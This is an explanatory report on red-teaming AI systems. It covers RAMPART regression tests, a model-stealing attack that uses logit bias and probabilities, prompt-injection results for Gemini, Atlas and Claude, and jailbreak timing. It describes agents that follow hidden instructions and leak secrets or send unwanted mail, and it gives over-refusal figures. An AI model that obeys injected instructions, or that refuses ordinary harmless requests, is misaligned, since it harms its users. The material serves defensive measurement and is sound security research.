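Microsoft released RAMPART, short for Risk Assessment and Measurement Platform for Agentic Red Teaming, as free software in May 2026. A product's engineers use it to write, run and maintain regression tests based on a red team's findings. RAMPART uses components from PyRIT but makes them available through pytest, a testing tool that many Python programmers already use.

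Suppose a red team finds that a hidden instruction in a shared document can make an office assistant email out confidential files. An engineer first writes an adapter, a thin layer of code that opens a session with the assistant, passes messages to it and returns its responses. Each assistant needs only one adapter. The test then plants the document where the assistant will find it, such as in Microsoft's OneDrive, and sends a harmless request. In the example in Microsoft's *RAMPART Documentation*, the request is for a summary of the third-quarter reports, and the test fails if the assistant calls its email function.

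After each reply, an evaluator checks whether a particular event has occurred, and the test stops early if it has. According to Microsoft's *Overview* of the tool, the built-in evaluators can check whether the agent called a tool, whether its reply contains certain text, and whether it caused a side effect. Engineers can combine these checks. The results are reliable only if the adapter accurately records what the agent did.

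RAMPART separates attacks, which test for behaviour the agent should avoid, from probes, which test for behaviour it should show. The same check can serve both purposes. For example, an attack test fails if the assistant emails a file because of instructions in a document, and a probe fails if the assistant can no longer email a file when its user asks. Using both gives a team some protection against fixes that stop attacks by making the product useless, like the refusals in *CHASE*.

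Because an agent's behaviour varies, an engineer can have RAMPART repeat a test in fresh sessions and set the share of runs that must be safe. By default, every run must be safe, but Microsoft's examples use ten runs and a threshold of 80%. With so few runs, an unsafe agent can easily pass by luck, as calculated earlier. An 80% threshold also allows an agent to pass when an attack works one time in five.

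Microsoft's *pytest Integration* describes the 80% threshold as the minimum pass rate, but also says that any unsafe run fails the whole group. A group with nine safe runs out of ten would pass under the first rule and fail under the second, so a team should find out which rule its version follows before relying on the result.

The tests can run automatically whenever somebody changes the code, a practice called continuous integration, and a failed test can block the change. A developer who gives the agent a new tool or data source can add the matching safety test in the same change. Microsoft describes the ownership as "intentionally flipped" because engineers treat a failed safety test like any other bug.

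This should make findings harder to forget, but teams still need people to fix them. The engineers under pressure to release the product also control the tests, and could lower a threshold or remove a test that keeps failing. RAMPART's coverage was also narrow at release. It has labels for nine kinds of harm, including jailbreaks and data leaks, but the documentation lists only one ready-made attack, prompt injection through material that the agent reads. Teams have to add others themselves.

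### The claim that RAMPART saves a week of work

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team and led the 2020 survey of industry, says RAMPART cut the manual work of responding to a reported fault from a week to hours (CyberScoop, *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents*). That work consisted of reproducing the fault, finding variants, patching them and testing again. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* quotes him as saying "weeks" rather than a week. He told the site that the incident team had generated 100 variants of one reported vulnerability, applied mitigations to all of them and used RAMPART to check the results.

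This is the company's claim about its own tool. Neither article gives timings, the number of incidents, or the share of variants that still worked after the fix. The saving is plausible, since generating and rerunning 100 variants by hand would be slow.

If engineers design a filter using all 100 variants and then test it on the same 100, a perfect result may show only that the filter recognises those variants. They could instead design it using 70 and keep the other 30 for the test, although this would still be a static test rather than an adaptive one.

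### When outsiders find the fault

Outside researchers can't add a test to a company's development process, so they have to attack the running service, tell the provider what they found, and wait for it to make a change. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this with commercial models from OpenAI and Google in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

Their attack uses a simple fact about a language model's last layer. This layer turns $h$ internal numbers into a score for every token, or word fragment, in a vocabulary of $l$ tokens:

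$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g(p)$ is the list of $h$ internal numbers, $W$ is a matrix with $l$ rows and $h$ columns, and $z$ is the resulting list of scores. Since $h$ is much smaller than $l$, the scores can vary in only $h$ independent directions. If $h$ were 2 and the vocabulary had three tokens, all outputs would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space, and any output would be a combination of two independent ones. An attacker can therefore find $h$, the width of the model, by collecting outputs until each new one is a combination of earlier ones, then counting the independent outputs. The attacker can then calculate $W$, up to an unknown $h \times h$ transformation.

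OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. Together, these two features were enough to reconstruct the complete list of scores, which the providers did not publish.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the team not to publish those for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers deleted the data from the attack. The attack did not give them a usable model, and they saw no way to extend it beyond the last layer.

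According to the companion web page to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team had known of the method since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They built a working version in November and notified the vulnerable providers in December. Google changed its service after the standard 90-day disclosure period, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the researchers then published.

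Three months is a long time beside the hours claimed for RAMPART, but the two figures measure different work. The providers had to decide which features to take away from paying customers, and a testing tool can't make that decision for them. Carlini and colleagues discuss several options:

| Possible fix | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Detect suspicious patterns of queries | Attackers can often evade such detectors |
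| Remove logit bias | Customers use it to control the model's output |
| Forbid logit bias and probabilities in the same query | The attack becomes dearer but remains possible |
| Limit biased queries for each prompt | The provider must track queries across all users, which threatens privacy |
| Add noise to the scores | The scores become less useful |
| Redesign the last layer | The model becomes less efficient |

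Adversarial training would not stop the leak. The leak follows from the shape of the last layer, so a retrained model with the same shape would have it too.

OpenAI and Google both restricted queries that combined logit bias with probabilities. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack costs ten times as much when the two features are not both available. Extracting the final layer of ada would still cost only about $40, but for a larger model the estimated cost would rise from up to $8,000 to up to $80,000. The fix therefore deters attackers more when the model is large. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so it did not need to change anything.

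A second team independently found the same weakness and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). In February 2024, while the providers were still preparing their changes, this team collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated the model's width at 4,096. OpenAI had asked the first team to withhold this figure, but the second team published its estimate, so a provider can't rely on one team's silence to keep a weakness secret.

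The second team also disagreed about whether the fault needed fixing. It argued that customers could use the leak to notice when a provider had silently changed a model, and that this benefit outweighed the harm. But it agreed that hiding the probabilities was not enough on its own. Removing logit bias would stop the attack. Training a model with a different kind of final layer would also stop it, but would cost much more.

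Output probabilities can still reveal other details. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that 20 log probabilities from a single query were enough to tell which number format a model used, including in OpenAI's later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attack doesn't require logit bias, so a ban on combining logit bias with log probabilities would not stop it.

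## Whether testing has made deployed systems harder to attack

Someone has to attack a system again to find out whether a fix has made it harder to attack overall, and the result depends on how they attack it.

Rerunning old attacks is the weakest test of a repaired system, because the developer knew about them when making the fix. New attacks designed for the repaired system provide stronger evidence, especially when outsiders carry them out on successive versions. The best evidence would be a fall in the share of criminals' attempts that succeed. Most of the published figures come from developers testing their own systems.

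### The same attacks run again

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) reports results from the "break-fix" cycle Microsoft used to harden its released Phi-3 language models. After each round of attacks, engineers used the red team's findings to prepare more training data. The red team imitated people who simply ask for harmful content and people who know some common jailbreaks. They used PyRIT, a free packaged tool, to send prompts and score the replies, then corrected the scores by hand.

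On prompts from the red team's own collection, the finished models gave 75% fewer harmful replies on average than versions without safety training. That figure probably overstates the red team's effect, because some of the training data targeted the risks the team had reported, and ordinary safety training would have achieved part of the reduction without a red team.

Another of Microsoft's tests suggests a smaller gain. In automated conversations meant to make a model break its rules, the older Phi-2 gave a harmful reply 15.0% of the time, and the three Phi-3 models did so 10.7% to 12.3% of the time, a fall of 18% to 29%. Phi-2 is a different and smaller model, so it is not a proper baseline here either.

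A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more prompts of every kind. In a public test, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of unsafe prompts but also 26.4% of harmless ones, while Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% and 2.4% respectively.

Google DeepMind has published a more informative before-and-after test. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an in-house system that has attacked successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. Each test gives Gemini an invented conversation containing a secret, such as a passport number, then has it open an email or calendar entry with a hidden instruction. The attack counts as successful only if Gemini calls a function that sends the secret to the attacker, so there is little room for scoring errors.

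The team used successful attacks on Gemini 2.0 to train Gemini 2.5. It then reran 1,799 prompts containing attacks built against the older model, and the success rate fell from 92% to 18%.

Some of that fall could have happened even if Gemini 2.5 were no safer. Suppose each attack has a one-in-five chance of working on any model. A tester tries 1,000 attacks on the old model and keeps the 200 that work. On a new model that is just as weak, about 40 of those 200 will work, so the success rate drops from 100% to 20%. But 1,000 new attacks on that model would still produce about 200 successes.

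Real attacks often transfer between models, so the effect is usually weaker than this, but it always favours the newer system. Testers can check for it by building attacks against the new model and trying them on the old one. If these attacks succeed much more often than attacks built against the old model do on the new one, the improvement is probably real.

### New attacks on the repaired model

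In addition to the rerun, Shi and colleagues built new attacks against Gemini 2.5 with the same three methods they had used on Gemini 2.0. Two of the methods, actor-critic and TAP (which PyRIT also contains), produce instructions in ordinary language. The third, beam search, adds a string of random-looking tokens. The table gives the share of test conversations in which each method's best attack stole a passport number.

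| Hidden in | Method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar entry | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar entry | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar entry | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47% in attack success rate. The six results average 89.4% for Gemini 2.0 and 42.1% for Gemini 2.5, so the drop is 47 percentage points, or 53% of the original rate. But an attacker can choose a method that works better than average, such as TAP, which would still succeed about half the time by email and nearly always through the calendar.

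The training data included attacks that used the email function but none that used the calendar function. TAP's results therefore suggest that Gemini learned to resist TAP better with the tool covered in training. The other two methods became much less successful with both tools, so at least some of the protection carried over to the calendar function.

TAP needed fewer queries to find its best attacks on Gemini 2.5 than on Gemini 2.0. Its best email attack took 2,160 queries instead of 2,700, and its best calendar attack took 2,160 instead of 4,320. The researchers had estimated that a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10. The email attack on Gemini 2.5 was less reliable, but there is no sign that it was more expensive to develop.

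Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stopping at the 18% figure would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness. They also used the same attack methods for training and testing, so a different method might succeed more often. For example, the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* later succeeded in every scenario against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model than the Flash version that Shi and colleagues tested.

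However, new attacks are not always stronger. Earlier in the project, the team added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, and ran the three methods against each. In eight of the 24 comparisons, attacks built on the undefended model worked better than attacks built for the defence. In those cases, the defence may have interfered with the search for attacks without removing the weakness, much as rounding hid the toy detector's gradient. A careful retest therefore includes both old and new attacks and counts whichever works better.

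OpenAI follows a similar cycle for the agent in its Atlas browser, which reads web pages and clicks on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent. The attacker proposes a hidden instruction, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the instruction and tries again several times before choosing a final version. It has an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

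In one test, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the chief executive a letter of resignation instead. According to OpenAI, the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the discoveries and released it to all Atlas users.

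In this case, testing clearly led to a fix in a deployed product. But OpenAI gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The most useful figure would be how often the attacker beats the new version after another equally long round of training.

### What a lower success rate is worth

Even a large fall in the success rate of a single attempt may not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

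$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose that a fix cuts $p$ from 40% to 10%. Over ten attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls only from 99% to 65%.

| Attempts | Chance of success before the fix | Chance of success after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 78% | 27% |
| 10 | 99% | 65% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 96% |

The fix still helps somewhat, because the attacker now needs ten attempts on average instead of two and a half. It helps most when the owner notices failed attempts and blocks the attacker after two or three. Without blocking, the owner would have to reduce $p$ to about 1% to keep the attacker's chance of success over ten attempts below 10%.

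Real attack attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been 38% and 99%.

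Repeated attempts helped less than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to exploit than others. In an extreme case, an average of 4.7% could mean that attacks succeed 47% of the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest. More attempts would then never break more than that tenth. But an attacker who can choose the scenario will look for the vulnerable ones, so a report needs to include both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios that were broken at least once.

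### One attack tool against several models

Anthropic gives both in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical report released with the model in July 2026. It used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, to test several models against prompt injections. Shade refines its attacks through search and reinforcement learning, with some ideas from human testers, and had 200 attempts at each scenario. For agents that use a web browser, Anthropic ran its own test with attacks by professional red-teamers, who had ten attempts at each scenario.

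| Setting | Attempts that beat Opus 4.8 | Attempts that beat Opus 5 | Scenarios lost by Opus 4.8 | Scenarios lost by Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 7.03% | 0.56% | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 7.14% | 0.54% | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 31.5% | 3.70% | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

These figures are for models that reasoned before answering and had no extra safeguards. Opus 5 did much better everywhere, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. In the coding tests, the success rate of attacks fell by a factor of about 13, while the number of scenarios that Shade could break fell by less than half. In the computer tests, Shade succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, where its success rate was 7.5% (15 of 200).

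The coding comparison also favours newer models, because Shade had refined its attacks on an earlier group of models before Anthropic used it on the latest ones. A new model therefore gets some of the same advantage as in the example above of rerunning 200 old attacks. The gap would probably shrink if Shade had as long to refine its attacks on Opus 5.

Anthropic's models also don't improve steadily. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the coding and browser tests. Claude Mythos 5 was about as resistant as Opus 5 when writing code, but red-teamers successfully attacked it in 71 of 129 browser scenarios. A company that read only the coding result would not have learned how vulnerable the model was in the browser.

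Anthropic added safeguards in a second set of tests. In the coding tests, a filter that checks outside material before the model acts on it reduced the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded from 23 to 15 for Opus 4.8 and from 13 to four for Opus 5. In the browser tests, with the strongest safeguards, attacks succeeded in one of 129 scenarios for Opus 4.8 and in none for Opus 5. Customers who already used those safeguards would have noticed little improvement from the newer model. Zero out of 129 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, if the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers would try.

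### What contests can add

Large attack contests collect attacks from people with different ideas, and the organisers can later replay the best ones on other models. Anthropic's card includes such a test, using attacks from a red-teaming competition. The chance of a successful attack on Opus within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for version 4.8 to 2.0% for version 5. For OpenAI's models, it was 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model of the next generation. Of the two newer models, only Opus 5 was clearly harder to attack than its predecessor by this measure.

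Anthropic produced these figures for its rival's models as well as its own, using a fixed set of attacks. It warns against comparing the other models directly with Gemini 3.1 Pro, because contestants had attacked that model in the competition and so had developed attacks that suited it. The same objection applies to any benchmark that reuses attacks developed against one of the models it tests.

A single contest can rank models under the same rules, but showing a trend takes at least two. Even then, the contestants will have learned from the first contest, and different people may enter the second. Anthropic had previously reported on a live contest in which people attacked its latest model directly for rewards, but the contest for Opus 5 was not ready when it published the model's card.

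### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a way past a model's safeguards. The institute doesn't sell the models it tests, so it is a more neutral judge than a developer. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse on the newer model.

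*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives matching times. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, a 42-fold increase. A skilled person could still do the work in a day, and the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested.

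The UK government described the result more broadly when it announced the report, as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", but the comparison covers only two models and one category of harm. Finding a jailbreak also involves luck, so another team might have needed three hours or 20. But the experts had six more months of practice when they attacked the newer model, which should have made them faster. The size of the increase is uncertain, but it seems unlikely to be due to chance alone.

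Protection is also uneven. Davies reports a case where jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours and those for other harmful content took ten minutes. Developers seem to have worked hardest on the requests they fear most. That is sensible, but it makes the 40-fold figure a poor guide to how hard it is to make, for example, a shop's chatbot insult its customers. Models that anyone can download were also 15 times easier to break than closed ones, no doubt partly because users can run them without any surrounding filters.

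The institute works with developers to improve the safeguards it tests, so this help may have caused some of the increase. The institute can't show how much, because it has no comparison group of models whose developers received no help.

Google's phishing filter in Chrome is a less encouraging case, since one team of outside researchers beat it before Google added a neural network and another beat it afterwards. Both teams needed expert labour, but nobody measured how much, so the filter may still have become harder to beat.

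### Gmail's spam filter

A change to Gmail's spam filter comes closer to a controlled experiment than any of the tests on language models. Spammers evade filters by misspelling words, inserting invisible characters or replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. This works because most text classifiers split words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and a misspelt word produces unfamiliar pieces. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a replacement for this step that encodes each character directly. A small neural network then gives a misspelt word nearly the same numerical representation as the correct one.

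The researchers, all from Google, used the free library TextAttack to run three published attacks on 1,000 news articles. The attacks fooled a classifier 71.3% of the time when it used SentencePiece, a standard vocabulary method, and 44.8% of the time when it used RETVec. The classifier was also more accurate on unaltered text with RETVec. When the researchers removed RETVec's small network that learned from misspellings, the attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time, so nearly all the protection came from the new way of encoding characters rather than from training on misspellings.

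Bursztein and colleagues replaced SentencePiece with RETVec in a version of Gmail's spam classifier and kept everything else the same. They tested both versions on Google's internal data, at a setting where 0.8% of legitimate messages would go to spam. The RETVec version caught 38% of the spam that the old version missed. The share of all spam caught rose by only about half a percentage point, which implies that the old version missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%.

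Google (2023) then announced that RETVec had improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%. If this refers to the same test, it can't be literally true, because a filter that already catches almost 99% of spam can't catch 38% more. Google also reported that false alarms fell by 19.4%, so the filter did not improve simply by blocking more mail.

Only one component changed, so it is reasonable to credit RETVec with the improvement. The test also used messages from real spammers, unlike any of the language-model studies above. But those spammers had presumably written their messages to beat the older filters. They could adapt to RETVec only after Google deployed it, and neither publication gives detection rates from a year later. TextAttack helped to measure the improvement, but spammers had exposed the weakness long before.

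### Counting real attacks

A fall in real incidents would be more persuasive than any laboratory test, but a count of incidents can mislead because it also depends on how often attackers try. If a fix cuts the success rate of attacks on AI agents by three quarters while attackers make ten times as many attempts, the number of successful attacks rises to two and a half times its earlier level, even though each agent has become harder to attack. The number can also fall without any fix if attackers lose interest for a year.

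The defender therefore needs to know how many attacks were attempted as well as how many succeeded. Email providers can estimate both reasonably well, because the messages pass through their servers and people notice spam in their inboxes. Prompt injections are much harder to count. An agent that has followed a hidden instruction may still give its user a normal-looking answer, so the user has no reason to report anything. Most companies in Microsoft's 2020 survey could not detect attacks on their models, so a low number of known incidents is weak evidence that testing worked.

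### Separating the model from its safeguards

A new version of a product often has both a new model and new filters, so a before-and-after figure for the whole product does not show which of them helped. Testers can separate their effects by trying every combination. Shi and colleagues did this for TAP attacks through the calendar. Besides the training, they tried a warning to the model not to reveal private information, which they placed after the outside text.

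| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, trained on attacks | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The warning alone stopped far more attacks than the training alone. The training helped more when combined with the warning, removing about two fifths of the remaining successful attacks. The warning is not necessarily better for a product, though, because people sometimes want an assistant to send private information to someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning would work less well against longer attacks than in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one function call.

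Anthropic has published a similar breakdown for agents that use a browser. Its in-house attacker had 100 attempts at each scenario, and the figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

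Switching from Sonnet 4.5 with the old safeguards to Opus 4.5 with the new ones lowered the attack success rate from 10.8% to 1.4%. Changing only the model lowered it to 7.6%, while changing only the safeguards lowered it to 1.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from the safeguards, which also helped the older models.

In both studies, safeguards around the model mattered more than the model itself. This is encouraging for companies that rent a model and can't retrain it, since they can still add their own safeguards. But the results come from particular tests, and attacks designed to beat these safeguards might do much better.

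There is some evidence that models don't become much harder to fool just because their general abilities improve. Davies found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini's abilities improved dramatically from early 2024 without a similar gain in its resistance to prompt injection, and that versions that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. So when resistance rises sharply, deliberate work on security is the more likely cause. That work includes testing, but also better filters and more training data, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

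### What developers publish

Developers choose which results to release. A company might run ten security tests on a new model that is no better than the last one. If each result is equally likely to go up or down by chance, at least one will almost certainly improve, and the company can publish that one. To rule this out, readers would need to know in advance which tests the company planned to report.

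Anthropic's card for Opus 5 is fairly reassuring in this respect because it includes unflattering results, such as Mythos 5's poor performance in the browser, and repeats tests from one model to the next. OpenAI's account of Atlas includes nothing comparable.

The type of test matters as much as the decision to publish. VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo, then still independent, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time in the basic test and 78.5% of the time in multi-message conversations. OpenAI's own system card had no equivalent figures. If a developer reported the multi-message result for one model and the basic result for the next, the jailbreak success rate would appear to fall 18-fold even if nothing had changed.

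### The missing comparison group

None of these studies compares systems whose owners tested them with similar systems whose owners did not. Almost all of them also come from companies that train their own models and have specialists to attack them. PyRIT's role in hardening Phi-3 is therefore little evidence of what happens when an ordinary company runs PyRIT, garak or Promptfoo on a chatbot built around another company's model. Such a company might fix all, some or none of the problems the tool finds.

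A study could test whether such tools make products harder to attack by assigning the tools at random. Half of a group of product teams would receive a tool and some training, and the others would carry on as usual. Some months later, outside testers who did not know which teams had received the tool would spend a fixed time attacking each product. Comparing companies that already use the tools with companies that don't would not show whether the tools made the difference, because companies that choose to test are probably more careful in other ways.

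Such a study would be expensive. Suppose the testers could break 80% of the untested products within a week, and the tool reduced this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 81 products in each group. At a week per product, that comes to about 162 weeks of skilled testing.

A large company could run a cheaper study by giving a tool to its product teams in stages, in random order, and comparing the teams that already have it with those still waiting. It could measure progress by how many hours testers need to break each product, which would show an improvement even if they eventually broke every one.
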